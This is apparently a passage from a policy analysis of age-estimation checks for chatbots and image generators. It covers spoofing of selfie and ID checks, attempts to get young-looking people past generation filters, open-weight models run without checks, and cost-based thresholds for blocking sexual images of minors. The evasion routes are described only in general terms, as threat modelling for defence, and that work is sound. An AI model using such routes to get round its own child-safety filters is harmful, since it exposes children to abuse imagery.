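The second check has weaknesses too. The Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems for validating identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that several were highly ineffective, none was robust, and only one met the target for security. These systems look for fraudulent documents, but a 16-year-old may be more likely to borrow a genuine card. To catch that, the service has to compare the card with a selfie. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports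 better results for these comparisons, with 10 of 16 systems meeting all the department's thresholds, though only five met its stricter goals.

### Uploaded and generated pictures

Content-side triggers leave different openings, because the provider has more control over some images than others:

| Target | User's selfie | Uploaded picture | Generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face at the camera | A live-person check may detect the attack | The service accepts existing pictures, so this check does not apply | No camera is involved |
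| Image file | Injection detection may help | The user chooses the file and may have altered it | The provider holds the original file |
| Surrounding system | Another person can take the check | The user can try another account or service | The user can send many requests or use another service |

An uploaded picture is the easiest of the three to tamper with, since the user can change it before the provider sees it. A check on the generated picture is the hardest to deceive, because the provider's own model made the picture and the user can influence it only through the request and any upload. A user can still keep rewording the request, hoping the estimator makes a mistake, but the provider sees every attempt and can suspend the account.

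The people attempting deception may also differ between checks on users and checks on uploaded images. User checks mainly have to withstand minors, and Ofcom asks services to guard against tricks that children can easily use. Someone trying to make sexual images of a child may be an adult with technical skill and time. A system that meets Ofcom's standard for users' selfies could therefore be too weak for uploaded images.

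### Open-weight models

None of these triggers can stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The user can download the weights and generate pictures without sending a selfie, prompt or image to anyone. If the developer supplies an age estimator with the model, the user can choose not to run it. Filtering the training data does not solve the problem either, because users can train the model further.

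A more accurate estimator would make no difference to this user. Other companies can still apply checks on services they control, such as a hosted open-weight model or the platform where someone posts the resulting picture. A determined user can avoid the hosting company's checks by running the model on their own computer, so a fall in harmful images on a hosted service doesn't necessarily mean that people are making fewer of them.

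### Figures that need retesting

Several of the accuracy figures most relevant to these triggers come from tests without deliberate deception:

| Published result | Images in the test | What a retest should add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: Idemia's algorithm judged 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over | Official portraits | Attempts to look older, retries and a working live-person check |
| NIST: miss rates by sex and region of birth | Official portraits | Whether deception succeeds more often for some groups |
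| Creţu and colleagues: LLaVA found 87.9% of child images in CC3M | Ordinary web pictures | Pictures altered to mislead the detector |
| OpenAI: the first Sora's classifier flagged 97.9% of realistic children | Realistic and fictitious people | Altered uploads, with separate results for older teenagers |
| Novikov and colleagues: JAM's average error was 3.5 to 4.7 years | Portraits from straightforward prompts | Requests designed to get young-looking people past the estimator |

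OpenAI's tests of finished images come closer, because they used adversarial prompts, but the published results do not isolate mistakes about age.

Testers could measure some of these effects without recruiting children. They could test adults aged 18 to 20, first while they cooperate and then while they try to pass as 28, and compare the estimates. This would show how much each kind of deception raises the estimated age and how often the live-person check detects it, though the results might differ for younger teenagers.

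## What each kind of error costs, and where to set the threshold

A higher threshold catches more minors but also stops more adults, so a developer has to decide how many adults to stop for each extra minor caught. With a selfie check, a wide margin above 18 is workable because most wrongly flagged adults can show an identity card. A generated person has no card, so the same margin blocks pictures of adults because they look young.

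### Who bears the cost

When a service mistakes a 16-year-old user for an adult, the user gets features meant for older people, such as violent roleplay. When it mistakes a 16-year-old in an uploaded photograph for an adult, the person harmed may never have used the service. Creţu and colleagues note that generated CSAM damages the reputation and mental health of the children it depicts and harms survivors of earlier abuse again. Even images of fictional children can do harm, because they may hinder investigations of real abuse.

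A wrongly flagged adult may lose a minute or access to a feature. ChatGPT lets such adults keep their accounts, with the teen protections switched on. Meta's settlement with US states is stricter. Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, objects that only parents can change the restrictions on teenagers' accounts, and only in exchange for detailed information about what their children do online. A 24-year-old mistaken for a teenager would presumably have to prove their age to escape these limits. The restrictions also burden teenagers whose age is estimated correctly, and a count of errors leaves that out.

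The most serious mistake for an adult is a false report to the authorities. OpenAI advises developers who report CSAM to include as much information as possible to help identify the suspect. If the picture shows a 20-year-old, the report could expose an innocent user to a criminal investigation. False alarms also take up reviewers' time and may require them to look at disturbing material. OpenAI recommends tools that limit reviewers' exposure, along with training and a well-being programme.

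### The expected-cost rule

Let π be the base rate, m(T) the share of minors whom the system misses at threshold T, and f(T) the share of adults whom it wrongly flags. Let C_m be the average cost of a missed minor and C_f the average cost of a wrongly flagged adult, in the same unit. Then

expected cost per person checked = π × m(T) × C_m + (1 − π) × f(T) × C_f

The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Raising the threshold from T₁ to T₂ is worthwhile if

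C_m / C_f > [(1 − π) / π] × [f(T₂) − f(T₁)] / [m(T₁) − m(T₂)]

The right-hand side is the number of extra adults flagged for each extra minor caught.

Some software returns a probability p that a person is a minor. Flagging that person then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and not flagging them has an expected cost of p × C_m, so the service should flag them if

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a minor does nine times as much harm as wrongly flagging an adult, the service should flag anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. If it does 999 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

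The check itself also has a drawback. Greene, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains that Meta will put every user, including adults, through a "rights-threatening age estimation process". This drawback is the same at every threshold, so it doesn't affect which threshold is best, but it may be a reason not to estimate ages at all.

Many people would refuse to say how many wrongly flagged adults would be as bad as the abuse of one child. A service can avoid stating a number by capping the share of minors it misses and accepting however many adults it flags as a result. But its choice of cap still implies a number, because the service decided that a stricter cap would stop too many adults.

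Companies may also weigh these errors differently from the people affected. A company pays for second checks and loses customers who give up, while the harm from a missed minor falls mostly on others unless a court or regulator intervenes. Ortutay reports that Meta's settlement includes specific goals for the share of minors identified as over 18, with regular outside audits. These goals give Meta a reason to catch more minors, but without a similar limit on wrongly flagged adults, a company could meet them by flagging almost everyone.

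### The trade-off for users

Results for Regula's July 2025 algorithm, which NIST calls regula-000, show the benefit of raising the challenge age. The shares of adults in the table come from Hanaoka and colleagues, who weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

| Challenge age | Adults sent to a second check | With a perfect estimator | 17-year-olds missed by Regula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4/54 = 7.4% | 5–10% |
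| 25 | 12.6% | 7/54 = 13.0% | 2.4% |
| 28 | 19.0% | 10/54 = 18.5% | 0.5% |
| 31 | 25.5% | 13/54 = 24.1% | 0.5% or less |

A perfect estimator would send only adults younger than the challenge age to a second check. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 25, so at a challenge age of 25 it would send 7/54 of adults, or about 13%. Regula's algorithm sends almost the same share as a perfect estimator at every threshold, so most of these checks result from setting the challenge age above 18, not from inaccurate estimates. At 22 and 25 it sends slightly fewer adults, because it overestimates the ages of some young adults and lets them through.

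The burden of second checks falls mainly on young adults. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm sends 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to a second check. Adults of this age are also the least likely to have a driving licence, and some groups of them face the check more often than others.

A better estimator therefore helps adults only if the service uses it to lower the challenge age. A service that switched to an algorithm with a lower miss rate, such as Dermalog's, but kept the challenge age at 25 would still stop nearly everyone under 25. Under NIST's weighting, lowering the challenge age by one year would spare about 1.9% of adults from being stopped.

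Most chatbots and image generators have more 20-year-old users than 70-year-old ones. If a service's adult users were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 34, even a perfect estimator would send 41% of them to a second check at a challenge age of 25, and 59% at a challenge age of 28.

The expected-cost rule shows how quickly the benefit of a higher challenge age shrinks. Suppose 5% of users are 17 and the rest are adults with NIST's even spread of ages:

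| Change in challenge age | Extra adults checked per extra minor caught |
|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | 14 to 42 |
| 25 to 28 | 64 |
| 28 to 31 | More than 200 |

A service that raises its challenge age from 25 to 28 in effect judges that missing one 17-year-old is worse than making 64 extra checks. That may be reasonable if the check takes a minute and the feature is pornography, but it is harder to justify for slightly more violent stories. If 17-year-olds made up 20% of users, the same change would require only about 13 extra checks per minor caught, so a service popular with teenagers has a stronger case for a high challenge age.

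### NIST's "ineffectiveness" score

Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the miss rates for different ages into one number, which they call ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness(T) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ mᵢ(T) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The sums cover every age i below the legal limit. Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, pᵢ is the likelihood that a person of that age would try to get past the check, and mᵢ(T) is the share of people of that age whom the estimator puts at or above T. The score is a weighted average of miss rates. It equals the unweighted share of minors missed only if minors of every age are equally likely to try.

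Hanaoka and colleagues intended older teenagers to count most. In their example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past the check, compared with 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They call this model ad hoc and suggest replacing it with local evidence.

But the formula they print for pᵢ has the ages the wrong way round. It gives a 14-year-old about 20 times the weight of a 17-year-old, and the published scores match it. The choice of weights makes a large difference for Regula's algorithm at a challenge age of 25:

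| Weighting | Result |
|---|---|
| Published ineffectiveness score | 0.3% |
| Ages 14 to 17 weighted equally | 1.0% |
| Weights as the text describes, highest at 17 | 1.9% |
| 17-year-olds only | 2.4% |

A developer who took the published 0.3% as the share of minors who get through would underestimate the true number by a factor of about three in a group with equal numbers of each age. If older teenagers were the most likely to try, the developer would underestimate it by a factor of about six.

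The companion measure, inconvenience, is the share of adults sent to a second check, shown in the earlier table. Its formula also has weights for population and likelihood of use. NIST sets all the weights equal, but a service can replace them with weights based on the ages of its own users.

### When few pictures show children

With uploaded pictures, the number of false alarms depends heavily on what share of the pictures show children. On the LAION-Face pictures, Amazon Rekognition found 86.1% of the child images and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the others. The next table applies those two rates to 100,000 uploads.

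| Share showing a child | Child images found | Child images missed | Other images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9%, as in LAION-Face | 10,246 | 1,654 | 6,255 | 62% |
| 1% | 861 | 139 | 7,029 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 14 | 7,093 | 1% |

At a base rate of 1%, reviewing each flagged picture for 30 seconds would take about 66 hours, most of it spent on pictures of adults.

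A flag that is right 11% of the time can still justify a mild response. By the expected-cost rule, a service should act on the flag if missing a child does more than about eight times as much harm as wrongly flagging an adult. Making another filter slightly stricter could easily meet that test, but closing the user's account probably would not.

### Adding a sexual-content signal

Most pictures of children are harmless, so a service that wants to stop sexual images of children can require a second signal before it acts. As an illustration, suppose it combines Rekognition's rates with those of Sora 2's sexual-content filter, which caught 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. If the two signals make mistakes independently, the service would flag these shares:

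| Picture | Age signal only | Sexual-content signal only | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | 86.1% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary image of a child | 86.1% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 86.4% |
| Sexual image of an adult | 7.1% | 98.4% | 7.0% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary image of an adult | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 9.3% |

Requiring both signals almost eliminates false alarms on ordinary pictures, but it misses slightly more sexual images of children (15.3% instead of 13.9%). It hardly changes the result for sexual images of adults, because the second signal fires on nearly all of them, so the outcome depends on the age estimate.

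The effect on reviewers is much larger. A set of a million pictures might include 100 sexual images of children, 10,000 sexual images of adults and 50,000 ordinary images of children, with the rest being ordinary images of adults. The age signal alone would flag about 110,600 of them. Requiring both signals would cut this to about 3,400, but would also miss one or two more of the 100 illegal images. Even then, only one flag in 40 would be correct, so a service could not responsibly report users based on the two signals alone.

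These figures may be optimistic, because the age estimator and the other filter may make mistakes on the same pictures. Creţu and colleagues point out that sexually explicit conduct is also hard to define. Pictures of dancers or swimmers could therefore cause false alarms more often than in Sora 2's test.

Combining the scores can work better than combining two yes/no answers. Suppose one system gives a 30% chance that the person in a picture is under 18, and another gives a 60% chance that the picture is sexual. If both scores must exceed 50% for the picture to be blocked, it passes because the age score is too low. But if the two probabilities are independent, multiplying them gives an 18% chance that the picture is both sexual and of a minor, which is more than enough reason to block it given how serious the harm is.

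### No second check for a generated person

Mara's brother, the hypothetical 20-year-old from the first section, has to show his identity card when a selfie check uses a challenge age of 25. If an image generator draws a man who looks exactly like him, nobody can show a card for the man in the picture. The prompt may state an age of 20, but the user can type any number.

The cost of a wrongful flag is therefore different in the two cases. Let k be the cost of completing a second check, D the cost of being refused, and r the share of flagged adults who cannot or will not complete the check. Then

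C_f for a user = k + r × D

C_f for a picture of a generated adult = D

For instance, if k is 1, D is 20 and r is 10%, a wrongful flag costs 3 on average for a user and 20 for a generated picture. If a missed minor cost 180 in both cases, the service should flag a user when the chance that they are a minor is above 1.6%, but a generated person only when it is above 10%. Applying the selfie check's 1.6% threshold to generated pictures would block too many of them.

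Often, though, the two kinds of error do unequal harm. If the picture is sexual and the harm of missing a minor is 19,980 in the same units, the cut-off for a generated person falls to 0.1%, and a wide margin is justified even though it blocks many lawful pictures. For a generated portrait of a 20-year-old at a bus stop, a mistake about age does almost no harm, so a wide margin has little benefit.

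Applying the margin only to sexual content reduces the number of ordinary images of adults that are wrongly blocked. If an estimator put 88% of generated 20-year-olds below 25, as Regula's algorithm does with real ones, a service that blocked everyone estimated to be below 25 would block 88% of ordinary pictures of 20-year-olds. If the service also required a sexual-content signal with a 2.4% false alarm rate, it would block about 2% of them. Because of the margin, it would still block most sexual images of 20-year-olds.

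The service can also offer to redraw the person to look older. This is often only a minor inconvenience when any adult will do, as in an advertisement, but it doesn't help someone illustrating a novel about first-year university students.

Real people in uploaded pictures have a true age, but the uploader usually can't prove it. A feature such as Sora 2's cameo, which let people approve the use of their own likeness, could in principle record that the person had passed an age check. The second check would then work, but only for people who had signed up for the feature.

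### Matching the response to the harm

A service can set different thresholds for different content. Regula's algorithm needs a challenge age of 22 to miss fewer than 10% of 17-year-olds, 23 to miss fewer than 5%, and 26 to miss fewer than 1%. A service could use 22 for a mildly violent game and 26 for pornography, so a 24-year-old would have to show a document only for pornography.

Roblox, a gaming site that accepts children under 13, limits its check in a similar way. Ortutay reports that players need a video selfie only to chat with other users. People who only play therefore avoid the check and its errors.

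Developers can vary the response as well as the threshold. OpenAI suggests that they use the results of its Moderation API to block content, send it to human reviewers, intervene on an account or make repeated misuse harder. These responses affect innocent users very differently. A refused picture is a nuisance, so a weak signal may be enough to justify it. A ban takes away the whole service, and a report can bring in the police, so both require much stronger evidence.

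Collecting that evidence by counting repeated flags can punish heavy users. If a detector wrongly flags 7.1% of pictures of adults, someone who uploads 100 pictures of adults has a 98% chance of getting at least three flags. Also requiring a sexual-content signal reduces that chance to less than one in 1,000 for ordinary pictures. The errors may not be independent, either. A young-looking adult who keeps editing pictures of herself could be flagged nearly every time, so a service should treat repeated flags on the same face as one piece of evidence.

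OpenAI recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity signals. For a generated person, the legal test is generally how old the person looks, which a reviewer can judge directly. Reviewers will still disagree, so the rule for combining their answers acts as another threshold. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of judging a figure to be under 18, at least one will do so 66% of the time, but a majority will do so only 22% of the time. A service might block a sexual image after one such judgement but require a majority before it penalises the account.

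A reviewer is less useful when the photograph shows a real person. Someone who looks 22 may be 17, and a second opinion can't establish their age. If the request is to sexualise the person, refusing does less harm than trying to find out how old they are.

Appeals correct some wrongful flags, but minors mistaken for adults rarely complain about gaining a feature. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too low. Ortutay reports that some Roblox users have complained of inaccurate age estimates, but we can't tell from those complaints how many children the software mistook for adults.

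An outside auditor could look for missed minors by asking a random sample of people who passed the selfie check to prove their age. The sample would have to be large. With Regula's algorithm, a challenge age of 25 and a user base in which 5% are 17, only about 14 of every 10,000 people who pass would be minors. Some of those minors would refuse or borrow a card, so the auditor would also need to follow up with people who did not respond. To study errors that affect adults, the auditor could look at a sample of adults who abandoned the second check and find out, among other things, how many had no document to offer.
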